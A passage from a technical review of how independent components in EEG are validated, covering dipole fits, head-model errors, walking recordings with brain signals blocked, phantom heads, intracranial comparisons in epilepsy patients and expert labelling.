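The share of near-dipolar components also depends on how many components the analyst extracts. Ablin, Cardoso and Gramfort (2020) used the same collection of recordings in *Spectral independent component analysis with noise modeling for M/EEG source separation*, reducing the data to between 10 and 69 dimensions before running ICA. When Infomax extracted ten components, about 70% had a residual variance below 10%, compared with the 41.6% that Delorme and colleagues had found with the full set of 71. Percentages from different studies are therefore hard to compare unless the studies extracted similar numbers of components.

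*PWC-ICA* (2016) found, using simulated recordings with known sources, that a component can fit a dipole well without closely matching any true source. The simulation placed 13 sources on the cortex, ten of them in groups whose members influenced each other. It used a realistic head model to calculate the signals at 64 electrodes and added noise as strong as the signal. AMICA, extended Infomax and FastICA each returned many components whose dipole fits had a residual variance below 15% but which matched none of the 13 sources well in position or time course. Each algorithm found only one component that fitted a dipole, lay fairly close to a true source and had a correlation above 0.8 with that source's time course.

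The new method in the same study, which also accounts for how quickly the signals change, returned only six components below 15%. All six were reasonably close to real sources, and four had correlations above 0.8. The new method would have ranked last of the four methods if they had been judged by the number of good dipoles.

Many of the false dipoles probably arose because the algorithms had to return 64 components for 13 sources. The extra components had to describe something else, and noise at a single electrode can produce a map like those of sphering. When the team kept only 13 randomly chosen channels, the methods no longer differed significantly. Real recordings may contain more sources than this simulation, and the simulated sources were strongly linked, which violated ICA's assumption of independence. We therefore can't use the simulation to estimate how many near-dipolar components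 in real EEG are false, but it shows that standard algorithms can produce many false ones.

The study also tested the new method on the recordings of Delorme and colleagues. One version found about as many near-dipolar components as AMICA and extended Infomax, although the versions generally removed less mutual information than those two. Some versions appeared to depart from the straight line. This is understandable because the method optimizes for independence in a combination of the signals and their rates of change, which MIR does not measure. The departure is further evidence that the line describes a family of similar algorithms.

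### Errors from the head model

An inaccurate head model can make a real cortical source fail the test. According to Delorme and colleagues, replacing a model built from a person's own MRI scan with a sphere adds about 3 percentage points to the residual variance on average. That is about half of the 6% limit at which they found the strongest relation between independence and dipolarity. A component with 7% residual variance might therefore come from a single patch of cortex that the spherical model fits badly.

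With an inaccurate head model, a dipole can also fit well but be in the wrong place. *Data-driven head model individualization from digitized electrode positions or photogrammetry* (2026) simulated 2,200 dipoles in 22 individual heads and then located them with other head models. Adapting the model to the individual improved the estimated positions, but the median residual variance (the mismatch at the electrodes) was low for every model, including two standard templates, so it gave little indication of the position error.

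Liu, Downey and colleagues (2023), in *Comparison of EEG Source Localization Using Simplified and Anatomically Accurate Head Models*, fitted dipoles to real components from younger and older adults who had walked on uneven ground. They fitted each component with both generic head models and detailed models made from the person's MRI scan. The resulting positions differed by up to 2 cm in both age groups. Using measured electrode positions in the generic model reduced the difference by about 6 mm. The true source positions were unknown, so these figures are only differences between models, and the detailed model may have errors of its own.

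Liu and colleagues required a brain component to have a residual variance below 15%, a brain label from an automatic tool, a spectrum that fell with frequency and little sign of muscle activity. They then inspected every component by eye.

Skull conductivity is another source of error, because published estimates of it differ by a factor of several hundred. *Validating EEG source imaging using intracranial electrical stimulation* (2023) tested its effect with electrical pulses at known points inside the brain. Position errors were larger for deep sources when the model's skull conductivity was set low, and larger for shallow sources when it was set high. A dipole's depth is therefore usually less certain than its direction from the centre of the head, and an implausibly deep dipole doesn't prove that the component is false.

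### Extended patches and two-sided sources

A real source has some width, so a point dipole is always a simplification. In *EEG noise model in cortical source localization*, Akalin Acar and Makeig instead searched for a compact area of active cortex that could explain each map. To estimate how certain the maps were, they also resampled one person's recording 50 times, ran ICA on each version and measured how much each component's map varied.

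Accounting for this variation moved the estimated sources of nine brain components by 14.6 mm on average, in some cases to a neighbouring sulcus or gyrus. The data came from one person, and the true positions were again unknown. Still, the shift is about as large as many errors from generic head models, and an ordinary dipole fit does not include it because it treats the component's map as exact.

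Some components come from two matching areas in the left and right halves of the brain. *Electroencephalographic Brain Dynamics Following Manually Responded Visual Targets* (2004) describes alpha components at the back of the head whose maps fit a pair of dipoles, one in the left visual cortex and one in the right. The corpus callosum, the thick bundle of fibres between the two halves, may keep the two areas synchronised. If their relative strength and timing stay constant throughout the recording, ICA can't separate them and returns one component whose map is the sum of their two maps.

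A two-sided component can fail the single-dipole test even though ICA has recovered a real pattern of brain activity. Such a component can also pass the test. One of the better-fitting maps that Delorme and colleagues gave as examples probably came from neighbouring areas on either side of the midline. A single dipole fitted to such a map ends up between the two areas, and you can't tell from its low residual variance that there are two.

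Analysts can instead fit a symmetric pair of dipoles. The pair always fits at least as well as a single dipole, because setting one member's strength to zero leaves a single dipole. A lower residual variance alone therefore does not show that a source is two-sided. In *EEG Effective Source Projections Are More Bilaterally Symmetric in Infants*, Piazza, Cantiani and colleagues (2020) fitted pairs only to maps that looked symmetric, which they selected using software and then a visual check.

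By this criterion, 17 of 391 brain components (4.3%) from 18 adults were two-sided. This is about one per person, which agrees with the estimate of Delorme and colleagues. In 34 six-month-old infants, 114 of 824 components (13.8%) were two-sided. Ignoring two-sided sources therefore has little effect on a count of dipolar components in adults, but more in infants.

Some two-sided components are unstable. In Akalin Acar and Makeig's resampled data, one map had two peaks, and the strength of one peak varied greatly from version to version. Another map showed only a trace of activity on the right side, which appeared in some versions but not others. They concluded that the second area had taken part only some of the time, which a single fixed map can't represent.

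## Walking recordings with brain signals blocked

A dipole fit can show that a component might come from one patch of cortex, but not how often a false component passes the same test. Researchers can measure that rate by running the analysis on a recording that contains no brain signals. In *Independent Component Analysis of Gait-Related Movement Artifact Recorded using EEG Electrodes*, Snyder, Kline and colleagues (2015) did this with people walking on a treadmill. About 1% of the components passed as brain activity. Most of these appeared to come from areas where researchers expect brain activity during walking, and in six of the ten people such components appeared in both halves of the data.

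### How walking disturbs the electrodes

Movement artifact is voltage that arises in the recording equipment when the body moves. *Dual-sided EEG electrode signals have varying correlations that depend on movement characteristics* describes two main causes. The electrodes shift against the skin, which changes their electrical contact, and the cables swing, which rubs and bends their insulation and generates noise. The artifact can be larger than the brain's signals.

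Researchers disagree about how much motion artifact ends up in walking EEG. *Negligible Motion Artifacts in Scalp Electroencephalography (EEG) During Treadmill Walking* compared EEG with the acceleration of the forehead. The rhythm of the steps was strong in the acceleration but nearly absent from the EEG at speeds up to 3.0 km/h (0.8 m/s). At 4.5 km/h, minor signs of it appeared at electrodes near the edge of the scalp.

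Kline, Huang and colleagues (2015), in *Isolating gait-related movement artifacts in electroencephalography during human walking*, instead recorded the artifact by itself, using the same method as Snyder and colleagues. The artifact differed considerably between people, speeds and electrodes, and it did not correlate well with head acceleration. EEG that doesn't resemble the acceleration could therefore still contain a lot of artifact. The artifact's power also rose and fell in patterns similar to some published findings about brain activity during walking.

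### A swim cap and a wig

Snyder and colleagues had ten healthy young people wear a silicone swim cap, which blocked all electrical signals from the head. Over it they wore a short wig soaked in conductive gel, which served as a false scalp because electrodes need a conducting surface to record voltage differences. The wig's resistance was about 0.9 megohms. Nordin et al. (2018), in *Dual-electrode motion artifact cancellation for mobile electroencephalography*, give 0.001 to 0.1 megohms for dry skin, so the size of the artifact may have been somewhat different from that on a real head.

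The participants walked for ten minutes at each of four speeds, from 0.4 to 1.6 m/s, while 256 electrodes recorded. The team then processed the data as if they were ordinary EEG. They filtered out slow drifts, joined the four speeds into one recording per person, discarded noisy channels and kept an evenly spread subset of the rest, on average 126 per person. Using fewer channels raised the number of time points per entry of the unmixing matrix from about 19 to 79, above the usually recommended minimum of 30. Finally, they ran AMICA and fitted a dipole to each component. Another ICA program gave virtually identical results.

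AMICA returned about 1,250 components, and 72 of them (about 6%) had a residual variance below 15%. In Delorme and colleagues' ordinary EEG, almost half of the AMICA components were below a stricter limit of 10%. The recordings differed in other ways too, but the gap is large enough to suggest that pure movement artifact rarely produces dipolar maps.

Of the 72 dipoles, 63 lay outside the brain, so an analyst would have rejected them by position. The other nine each came from a different person. Seven had similar maps and lay along the midline, in sensorimotor and parietal cortex. Earlier studies had reported brain activity in the same areas during walking, so an analyst would have had little reason to doubt these positions. Of the remaining two, one lay in the cerebellum and the other at the very front of the cortex.

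The team also tested whether the false components were stable. They put the first half of the data from each speed into one 20-minute recording and the second half into another, then ran AMICA on both. In six of the ten people, the full recording and both halves all produced a near-dipolar component inside the brain, at positions that differed by no more than about 11 mm on average. The components in the cerebellum and at the front of the cortex did not reappear reliably. A stability test can therefore remove some false components, but not those with a repeating cause such as a person's gait, which is much the same in both halves of a recording.

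### Why artifact can look like cortex

Snyder and colleagues think ICA merged several artifacts into one component. Each step disturbs electrodes in different places at about the same time, so the disturbances are not independent. The merged component's map covers several places, and the best-fitting dipole lies somewhere between them. If the disturbances are on both sides of the head, the dipole is inside the brain, near the midline.

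The same laboratory had seen this in a motionless model head. When as little as half of the activity of two distant sources overlapped in time, ICA and the dipole fit returned a single source between them. The explanation also fits the position of the seven midline components. But the team did not test it on the walking data, and they mention small cap movements and tension on the electrodes as other possible causes.

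Other evidence did reveal that the components were false:

- Their maps were irregular, with asymmetries that are unusual for a brain source.
- Their spectra had peaks at about the step rate and its multiples, for example near 2 Hz at the fastest speed.
- Their power rose and fell during each stride over a broad range of frequencies, whereas the brain's response in a memory task was smaller and confined to a narrower range.

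None of these signs is conclusive alone. The spectral peaks were much weaker at the slower speeds, and components that the team considered real brain activity also showed some contamination at 1.6 m/s. Snyder and colleagues acknowledge that broadband changes can also come from the brain. The team also knew during their examination that every component in the blocked recordings was false, so the experiment doesn't show how often an analyst without that knowledge would accept a false component or reject a real one.

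### What a 1% error rate means in practice

Nine false components out of about 1,250 is 0.7%, which the team rounds to 1%. But most of the 1,250 are components no analyst would have kept. For a study of the brain, the important figure is the share of false components among those the analyst keeps.

Gonsisko, Ferris and Downey (2023), in *iCanClean Improves Independent Component Analysis of Mobile Brain Imaging with EEG*, recorded 45 people walking on flat and uneven ground. They kept 8.4 components per person after basic processing and 13.2 after an additional cleaning step. If movement adds 0.9 false components per person, as in the blocked recordings, then 11% of the components are false after basic processing and 7% after the additional cleaning. These are rough estimates. Gonsisko and colleagues also required an automatic tool to label each component as brain activity, which might have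 excluded some of the nine false components.

The risk is greater when researchers combine results across people. They usually group components by position and other properties, and some keep a group only if more than half of the participants contribute to it, as in *Human electrocortical dynamics while stepping over obstacles* (Nordin, Hairston and Ferris, 2019). Seven of the ten people in the blocked recordings had a similar midline component. If those components had been grouped together, the group would have met this threshold.

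However, the false components may be less common in real EEG. Snyder and colleagues measured how much information pairs of channels shared before and after subtracting the average of all channels. In the artifact recordings at 1.2 m/s, this subtraction reduced the average mutual information from 0.53 to 0.07, so most of the artifact was the same at every electrode. In ordinary EEG from people walking, the same step raised it from 0.26 to 0.44. If movement artifact had dominated the ordinary EEG, the value should have fallen. Snyder and colleagues also proposed adding recorded artifact to clean EEG from seated people to find out how ICA divides up the artifact when brain signals are present, which is still unknown.

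### Known signals in a moving model head

Researchers can also test ICA with a phantom head, a model made of conductive material with small antennas inside. The antennas emit known signals while a machine moves the head, so researchers can compare the components with those signals.

*Induction and separation of motion artifacts in EEG data* (2016) tested ICA on recordings from a phantom with three sources as it moved up and down at various speeds and amplitudes. The movement reduced the signal-to-noise ratio at the electrodes by up to 80%, but ICA still isolated all three sources in every condition and with three recording systems. The components recovered during movement correlated above 0.85 with those recovered at rest, and their signal-to-noise ratio was 400 to 700% higher than that of the electrodes.

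Nordin and colleagues made the movement more realistic by replaying the head motion of a person walking at up to 2.0 m/s. Their phantom had six sources, each with its own frequency between 7 and 37 Hz. With 40 ordinary electrodes, the components had an average correlation of 0.89 with the original signals. But the components' spectra did not each show one clear frequency, so ICA had not fully separated the sources despite the high correlation.

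The team then attached a second electrode to the back of each scalp electrode, facing outwards. These noise electrodes touched a conductive fabric instead of the scalp, so they recorded movement artifact but no brain signals. With all 80 channels, the average correlation rose only slightly, to 0.92, but each component now had the frequency of a single source. Bundled cables and the outer cap had also reduced the artifact, so the extra channels may not account for all of the improvement. The correlations had a standard deviation of 0.26 in both set-ups. Because no correlation can exceed 1, a spread that large means ICA recovered at least a few signals poorly.

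Richer, Downey and colleagues (2020), in *Motion and Muscle Artifact Removal Validation Using an Electrical Head Phantom*, added muscle activity by using a phantom that played four muscle signals alongside four brain signals. The power of the brain signals changed in time with the steps. Including noise electrodes and neck-muscle electrodes in the ICA improved recovery of the brain signals, and a subset of 32 noise channels and six muscle channels worked as well as the full set.

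The phantom results look much better than the swim-cap results, but the tests measure different errors. In a phantom, researchers check whether each known source has a matching component. Every source could have a match even if ICA also returned false components that looked like cortex, which the swim-cap experiment shows it can do. Signals from a phantom are also easier to separate than those from a living head, because a phantom contains only a few sources in fixed places. In Nordin and colleagues' phantom, the signals also occurred at random times, unrelated to the steps.

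### Separating brain from artifact in moving people

Nordin and colleagues used the noise electrodes as a negative control when they recorded nine people stepping over obstacles. They ran AMICA on the noise and neck-muscle channels alone and confirmed that their spectrum-based rules rejected every component. In the full recordings, the same rules kept 59 components per person, and the dipole test reduced these to 10. A drawback was that the rules also rejected the components over the visual cortex, which neck-muscle activity had contaminated. When the team repeated the analysis with the scalp electrodes alone, they found activity in similar brain areas, but it still contained movement artifact.

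In two studies reanalysed in *Optimizing EEG ICA decomposition with data cleaning in stationary and mobile experiments*, ICA also returned about three fewer brain components per person when people moved than when they stayed still. Many researchers therefore clean the data before running ICA, but Gorjan et al. (2022) write in *Removal of movement-induced EEG artifacts* that there are no clear guidelines on which method to use.

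Artifact subspace reconstruction (ASR) uses calm stretches of the recording as a baseline and removes patterns that are much larger. Another method, iCanClean, removes patterns in the EEG that correlate strongly with the noise electrodes. In *iCanClean Removes Motion, Muscle, Eye, and Line-Noise Artifacts from Phantom EEG*, Downey and Ferris (2023) compared the two on a phantom with ten brain sources, using a score based on the correlation between those sources and the electrodes. With all artifacts present, ASR raised the score from 15.7% to 27.6%, and iCanClean raised it to 55.9%, close to the 57.2% measured without added artifacts.

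Ledwidge, McPherson and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparison of Approaches for Motion Artifact Removal from Wireless Mobile EEG*, compared iCanClean with ASR in 21 people jogging along a short runway. They had no noise electrodes, so they gave iCanClean the frequencies in the EEG that lie mostly outside the range of brain activity. After iCanClean, ICA returned an average of 6.5 near-dipolar components labelled as brain activity, compared with 5.4 after ASR and 3.6 after minimal cleaning. iCanClean also left the least power at the step rate.

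The higher count is weak evidence that iCanClean revealed more brain activity. The swim-cap experiment showed that movement can produce near-dipolar components, and the labelling tool had not been trained on people in motion. Ledwidge and colleagues also ran ICA on only 15 channels, and a dipole can fit 15 weights more easily than 126.

The team therefore also looked for a known brain response. The runners saw a row of arrows and had to sidestep in the direction of the middle one. When the outer arrows point the other way, the brain normally produces a larger wave about half a second later. This difference appeared in eight people who did the task standing, and in the runners' data after cleaning with iCanClean. It was not significant after cleaning with ASR, but the team did not test whether the two methods differed.

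An earlier wave was smaller during running (4.5 µV) than during standing (7.5 µV) in the same eight people. The cleaning may have removed part of it, or the brain may respond less strongly during running. The team deleted only eye components before measuring these waves, so the results are evidence about the cleaning methods, not about the components labelled as brain activity.

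## Cortical components checked against electrodes inside the brain

Surgeons sometimes place electrodes inside the skulls of people with severe epilepsy to find where their seizures start. If researchers record the scalp EEG at the same time, they can compare a component's time course with activity measured in the brain, which is a more direct test than a dipole fit.

In small groups of patients, some components match signals recorded inside the brain, including a few from structures so deep that their activity is invisible in the raw EEG. But most of the tests involved epileptic discharges, and none measured what share of the apparent brain components in an ordinary recording comes from a single patch of cortex.

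### Who has electrodes inside the brain

Most of the patients have seizures that drugs don't control and that seem to start in one part of the brain. Removing that part can stop the seizures, but scans and scalp EEG don't always locate it. In those cases surgeons implant electrodes for a few days to three weeks, as Pigorini, Avanzini and colleagues (2024) explain in the review *Simultaneous invasive and non-invasive recordings in humans*. Doctors choose the electrode positions to suit the patient's treatment, and researchers have to work with the resulting coverage.

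Subdural grids are sheets of contacts that surgeons place on the surface of the brain after opening the skull. The contacts sit in insulating silicone, which weakens the brain signals that reach the scalp above. Depth electrodes are thin probes, each with a row of contacts. Surgeons insert them through small holes, which leaves the skull almost intact. The probes can reach the walls of sulci and deep structures such as the hippocampus, and they cause fewer complications than grids (4.8% compared with 15.5%, in a comparison that Pigorini and colleagues cite). Most recent studies with simultaneous scalp recordings use depth electrodes.

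A few recordings come from people with electrodes implanted for deep brain stimulation. Seeber, Cantonas and colleagues (2019) recorded three such people with 256 scalp electrodes for *Subcortical electrophysiological activity is detectable with high-density EEG source imaging*. Signals recorded in deep structures correlated with estimates computed from the scalp recordings. These estimates came from source imaging, which uses all the scalp electrodes together to estimate activity throughout the brain. The study therefore didn't test independent components, but it supports the idea that deep activity reaches the scalp.

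### Why both recordings have to run at once

To compare waveforms from the scalp and the brain, researchers need to record both at the same time with synchronized clocks. With recordings from different days, they could compare only averages, as with the paralysis recordings. A clock error of 10 ms shifts a 50 Hz wave by half a cycle, which changes a correlation of 1 to −1. For *Extracting seizure onset from surface EEG with Independent Component Analysis*, Barborica, Mindruta and colleagues (2021) recorded patients for days with two amplifiers. They fed the same 50 Hz wave into both and used it to correct the drift between the clocks.

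A correlation at zero lag also suggests that the component and the contact are picking up the same source. Volume conduction has no measurable delay, whereas activity that travels along nerve fibres from one area to another arrives some milliseconds later. Zero lag isn't proof, because two areas can also be active in synchrony.

### Resting activity near the hippocampus and insula

Fahimi Hnazaee, Wittevrongel and colleagues (2020), in *Localization of deep brain activity with scalp and subdural EEG*, combined scalp, subdural and depth electrodes in four awake, resting patients. The depth electrodes were in the hippocampus or in the insula, an area of cortex deep in a fold at the side of the brain. The team used ICA to separate sources of theta, alpha and beta activity, looked for components that correlated with a depth contact at zero lag, and fitted dipoles.

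In all four patients, some scalp components and some subdural components correlated significantly with at least one depth contact. The dipoles of these components lay significantly closer to the depth electrodes than the dipoles of components that did not correlate. Together, these results are stronger evidence than either alone, because the correlation depends only on the component's time course and the dipole only on its map. If the correlations were due to chance, we would not expect the dipoles to lie closer to the electrodes.

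The positions were rough, however. Dipoles from the subdural components were about 70%, or 2 cm, closer to the depth electrodes than those from the scalp components. If both figures describe the same averages, the scalp dipoles were roughly 3 cm away and the subdural ones about 1 cm. An error of 3 cm could place a source in the hippocampus when it is in the cortex at the side of the temporal lobe, or the reverse. Fahimi Hnazaee and colleagues still considered the scalp results comparable to the subdural ones, because surgeons had placed the subdural grids close to the depth electrodes and the grids had weakened the scalp signal.

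### Components at the start of a seizure

Barborica and colleagues tested whether a component could be used to find where a seizure begins. They recorded 14 patients with 20 to 37 scalp electrodes and up to 258 depth contacts, and analysed eight of them. Of the other six, four had no seizure during the recording, one had seizures that did not start in a single area, and one had a scalp recording obscured by muscle activity. Excluding this last patient makes the method look slightly better than it would in practice.

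For each patient, the team ran extended Infomax on the scalp EEG from 20 seconds before the seizure began to 10 seconds after. They kept components with residual variance below 10%, and an expert chose the one that best captured the seizure. The team then measured the coherence between that component and every pair of neighbouring depth contacts. Coherence is a kind of correlation computed separately for each frequency and moment. An expert had marked the start of the seizure in the depth recording, so the test doesn't show whether someone with only the scalp EEG would have chosen the same segment or component.

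Two of the eight patients had seizures that started near the surface of the brain, and in both, the component's coherence with the onset area was high. In one, the component contained fast, weak activity that was barely visible in the scalp traces, and its dipole was 4.4 mm from the nearest contact in the onset area. In the other, the component was most coherent with a contact pair in the onset area, but its dipole was 38.6 mm from that pair, too close to the middle of the head.

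The other six patients had deeper seizures, and their components matched poorly. The team had set the significance threshold so that pure noise would exceed it at 5% of the points tested. For contacts in the area of onset, coherence exceeded the threshold at an average of 5.9% of points over all eight patients, hardly more than noise would produce. Since coherence was high in two of the patients, it can't have been much above the noise level in most of the others.

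Dipoles were on average 47 mm from the centre of the area where the seizure began. Two alternative methods that allow for extended sources did no better (50 and 55 mm). Some of the components may have represented areas to which the seizure had already spread. Large active areas also tend to produce dipoles that are too deep, with little effect on the residual variance.

In one patient, a component also captured part of the activity of a small piece of tissue. A contact pair in the orbitofrontal cortex, above the eyes, recorded a slow rhythm of about 4 Hz and a fast discharge of 60 to 80 Hz at the same time. One scalp component contained the slow rhythm, but none contained the fast discharge. Barborica and colleagues suggest that the slow rhythm involved a much larger area of cortex. The fast discharge was probably too weak at the scalp for ICA to find.

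### Spikes that are invisible on the scalp

Between seizures, epileptic tissue produces brief spikes. *Extracting the invisible* (Ternisien, Cecchin and colleagues, 2023) tested whether ICA could recover, from scalp EEG, spikes that arise on the inner side of the temporal lobe, which contains the hippocampus and the amygdala. Depth electrodes in seven patients had recorded 1,949 of these spikes, in nine groups. Experts could not see the individual spikes in the scalp EEG, which had only 8 to 25 channels.

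The team averaged the scalp EEG around the spikes in the depth recording, ran ICA on the average, and ranked the components by kurtosis. A component passed if its peak came within 19.5 ms of the spike and stood out from the background, and if an expert accepted its waveform and scalp map. They repeated the test with 10 spikes, 20 spikes and so on, using three algorithms.

The component with the highest kurtosis passed in 53% of the tests, the second in 8% and the third in 3%. No algorithm was significantly better than the others. In most failures, the component peaked at the wrong time, often because the average included too few spikes or some remaining artifact. In some groups the spike moved from the first component to the second as the team added more data, so an analyst who always took the first component would have missed it.

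The percentages rest on less evidence than the number of tests suggests, because successive averages reused most of the same spikes. In one of the nine groups, no component passed with any of the algorithms when the team added the spikes in their original order. ICA also had very little data, since each average was one second long, or 512 time points. With 14 electrodes, that is fewer than three time points per entry of the unmixing matrix, far below the usual minimum of 30. Under these conditions 53% is respectable, but the team had used the depth electrodes to identify which moments to analyze.

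### Tests with magnetoencephalography

Pizzo, Roehri and colleagues (2019), in *Deep brain activities can be detected with magnetoencephalography*, recorded 14 resting patients with 248 MEG sensors and an average of 167 depth contacts. They compared ICA trained on short MEG segments around spikes in the depth recording with ICA trained on the whole MEG recording. Skull openings and surgical hardware distort MEG less than they distort scalp EEG, according to *What Are the Promises and Challenges of Simultaneous MEG and Intracranial Recordings?*

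To count as a match, a component's time course had to correlate at zero lag with the signal from a depth contact, and its amplitude had to vary with that signal's amplitude from one spike to the next. The second requirement is useful because any two spiky signals will correlate if their peaks coincide, but their amplitudes should not vary together unless something links them. The researchers also inspected every match by eye.

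| | ICA trained around spikes | ICA trained on whole recording |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with a component matching the inner temporal lobe | 8 of 14 | 6 of 14 |
| Matching components with a good source fit | 9 of 11 | 14 of 20 |
| Good fits located in the inner temporal lobe | 8 of 9 | 9 of 14 |
| Good fits that included the exact structure | 7 of 9 | 4 of 14 |

ICA could therefore find deep sources without information about when they were active, but their estimated positions were less reliable. Of the 115 components the team kept across all brain areas, only five stood out from the rest of the MEG signal at the moment of the spike, so very few would have been visible without ICA.

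With so many comparisons, some matches will occur by chance. Each analysis returned 20 components, and patients had an average of 73 usable pairs of neighbouring contacts, which makes 1,460 combinations. Even if none were related, a simple 5% significance level would produce about 73 matches. Pizzo and colleagues instead used a threshold based on the estimated share of false matches. The second test and the visual inspection then reduced 262 components to the final 115. Most of these are unlikely to be chance matches, although a few may be.

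A match is harder to interpret when a component correlates with several structures. In one patient, a component correlated with the hippocampus, the thalamus, the insula and a neighbouring area of cortex. ICA may have merged areas that were active together, since Pizzo and colleagues found that epileptic activity could involve several regions even at zero lag.

Epileptic spikes are unusually strong, so a test with normal brain activity is more relevant to most EEG research. In *Magnetoencephalography can reveal deep brain network activities linked to memory processes*, López-Madrona, Medina Villalon and colleagues (2022) recorded MEG while people recognized images they had seen before. A component that seemed to come from the inner temporal lobe appeared in every patient and every healthy volunteer. In the patients, its time course correlated selectively with signals from depth electrodes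 in the hippocampus and the nearby rhinal cortex, as the researchers had expected from its map. The healthy volunteers had no electrodes in their brains, so for them the identification rests on the component's resemblance to the one in patients.

*Studying memory processes at different levels with simultaneous depth and surface EEG* (2023) compared 391 scalp EEG signals with 965 pairs of depth contacts in 12 people. Running ICA on the scalp signals did not make it easier to tell which condition of a memory task a person was in. This is only weak evidence against the components. A full set of components contains the same information as the electrodes, so a decoder that can weigh all the channels may gain nothing from ICA even if the separation is perfect.

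### The reference recording is also a mixture

An electrode inside the brain also picks up more than one source, because current spreads through brain tissue. When ICA separated intracranial recordings from four epilepsy patients, with 39 to 87 usable contacts each, the largest component at a contact accounted for about 5% to 95% of that contact's variance, and for less than half on average. At one contact over the motor cortex, a single component made up 89% of the signal and showed the changes in rhythm that normally accompany finger movements. But ICA split an abnormal slow rhythm in the same patient's frontal lobe across several components, possibly because the rhythm appeared at different contacts at different times.

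The intracranial signals were still much less mixed than the scalp signals. In one patient, pairs of intracranial contacts shared on average about a sixth as much information as pairs of scalp electrodes. ICA reduced the shared information in both recordings, by about 60% inside the skull and 80% on the scalp.

Mixing can produce a false match. If a source in the outer cortex reaches both the scalp and a contact in the hippocampus, the scalp component will correlate with the hippocampal contact at zero lag even if the hippocampus is inactive. To reduce this risk, Barborica et al. and Pizzo et al. subtracted the signals at neighbouring contacts from each other. In an invented example, a distant source produces 20 µV at one contact and 19 µV at the next, while a local source produces 30 µV and 5 µV. Subtraction leaves 1 µV of the distant source and 25 µV of the local one. It also removes most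 of any local source that reaches both contacts almost equally.

Researchers can also run ICA on the depth recording itself. *Identification of Early Hippocampal Dynamics during Recognition Memory with Independent Component Analysis* (2024) did this to separate sources within the hippocampus of ten patients. *Combining independent component analysis and source localization for improving spatial sampling* (2024) used components from a first set of depth electrodes to estimate which areas were epileptic, then checked the estimate with a second implantation. The researchers caution that strongly correlated sources may end up in one component. If that happens both on the scalp and inside the brain, the two components will agree even though each mixes several sources.

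### Current injected at known sites

Depth electrodes can also deliver current, which creates a source whose position and timing are known exactly. The public dataset *Localize-MI* (2020) contains high-density scalp EEG recorded during such stimulation. It was intended as a ground truth for source localization, which estimates a source's position in the brain from a scalp map.

Barborica and colleagues used the same approach to test how accurate their dipole fits could be. For 135 stimulations in six of their patients, the average error was 18.9 mm. Their sparse scalp electrodes and standard head model are therefore unlikely to explain all of the 47 mm error for seizures. The rest probably comes from a wrong choice of component or from the seizures themselves, which are weaker at the scalp than a stimulation pulse and involve larger areas.

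A small localization error doesn't show that ICA can separate a source from the rest of the EEG. To test separation with stimulation, researchers would run ICA on the continuous recording and look for a single component that follows the pulses and has the right map. This test would be easy because the pulses are sharp and their timing is unrelated to brain activity. It would be harder if researchers scaled the recorded pulses down to the size of a brain signal and added them to ordinary EEG from the same person. Using overlapping pulses from two nearby sites would show when ICA begins to merge the two sources.

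### How much of the claim researchers have tested

The three studies that compared scalp EEG components with intracranial signals analysed 19 patients: four at rest, eight with seizures and seven with spikes. Their depth electrodes often targeted the hippocampus, amygdala or insula, where seizures commonly begin. Most EEG research instead interprets components from the outer cortex, such as alpha waves at the back of the head or rhythms over the motor areas. Those sources should be easier to recover because they are closer to the scalp. Results from the two patients with shallow seizures suggest the same, but that is a very small sample.

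Electrodes inside the brain cover only part of it, which limits both positive and negative results. If a component matches no contact, its source may lie in an area without electrodes. If it does match one, the true source may be a neighbouring area that is active at the same time but has no contact. A better test would use the component to predict the signal at every contact, including those where the signal should be absent. *Assessing Strengths and Limitations of Magnetoencephalography Source Imaging With Intracerebral EEG* (2026) describes such a comparison for MEG source imaging. In an example patient, the predicted and measured peaks were only 7.5 mm apart, but the two patterns had a correlation of 0.32 across all contacts. Looking only at the best-matching contact would have hidden most of that disagreement.

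A surgical hole in the skull or an insulating grid changes the scalp maps, which can cause errors in a dipole fit based on an intact head. It does much less harm to the separation itself, because ICA can work with abnormal maps as long as they stay fixed. Correlations between time courses are therefore more trustworthy in these patients than distances between dipoles and contacts. ICA can probably separate epileptic activity more easily than healthy activity from the same depth, because epileptic spikes are large and their sharp shape is far from Gaussian. The spikes recorded by Ternisien and colleagues averaged 729 µV at the depth contacts.

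Researchers have confirmed directly that ICA can produce components that follow activity at particular places in the brain. They have not measured how much activity from elsewhere those components also contain, because the true contribution of a brain area to the scalp recording is unknown even when an electrode is inside it. For most components that analysts label as cortical, the evidence is still the scalp map, spectrum and response to a task.

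## Components checked against expert labels

Most EEG studies cannot use eye trackers, paralysis or electrodes inside the brain, so a person or a program usually labels each component's source. *SPEED* (2024), a pipeline that prepares EEG for training neural networks, deletes any component that the ICLabel classifier assigns to an artifact class with more than 80% certainty.

Researchers usually test such classifiers against expert labels. Some classifiers agree with experts almost as well as experts agree with each other, at least on familiar kinds of recordings. A high score shows that a classifier labels components much as experts do, but the experts' labels may themselves be wrong.

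### The cues

*A practical guide to the selection of independent components of the electroencephalogram* (Chaumon, Bishop and Busch, 2015) and *ICLabel* (Pion-Tonachini, Kreutz-Delgado and Makeig, 2019) describe the signs experts look for.

| Class | Scalp map | Time course and spectrum |
|---|---|---|
| Eye (blink) | Strong at the forehead, near zero elsewhere | Large, brief deflections |
| Eye (sideways movement) | Opposite signs on the two sides of the forehead | Abrupt steps |
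| Muscle | Small area, often at the edge of the cap | Steady noise, strong above 20 to 30 Hz |
| Heart | Gradient from left rear to right front | Regular heartbeat spikes |
| Line noise | No typical map | Power concentrated at 50 or 60 Hz |
| Channel noise | A single electrode | Noise unrelated to other channels |
| Brain | Smooth, fits one dipole or a symmetric pair | Power falls with frequency, often with a peak between 5 and 30 Hz |

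No single cue is reliable. Chaumon and colleagues show a blink component with a residual variance of 5% and a muscle component with 9%, both low enough to count as near-dipolar. Another component, which they attribute to several brain areas working in synchrony, has a residual variance of 31%.

In two of Chaumon and colleagues' recordings, a brain component had a map much like that of a blink, and some human raters and two automatic tools took it for one. A real blink's map reverses sign at the electrodes below the eyes, but this component's map did not. The component also contained a strong response between about 300 and 700 ms. In the recording they used as an illustration, deleting the component removed this response at a frontal electrode.

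### How far experts agree

Three experts labelled every component in eight of Chaumon and colleagues' recordings. The team measured their agreement with Krippendorff's alpha:

α = 1 − (observed disagreement / disagreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for random labelling. The experts' score had a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.51, so they disagreed about half as much as they would have by chance. They then discussed the components until they reached a consensus, labelled the ones they could not agree on "other", and used the resulting labels as ground truth.

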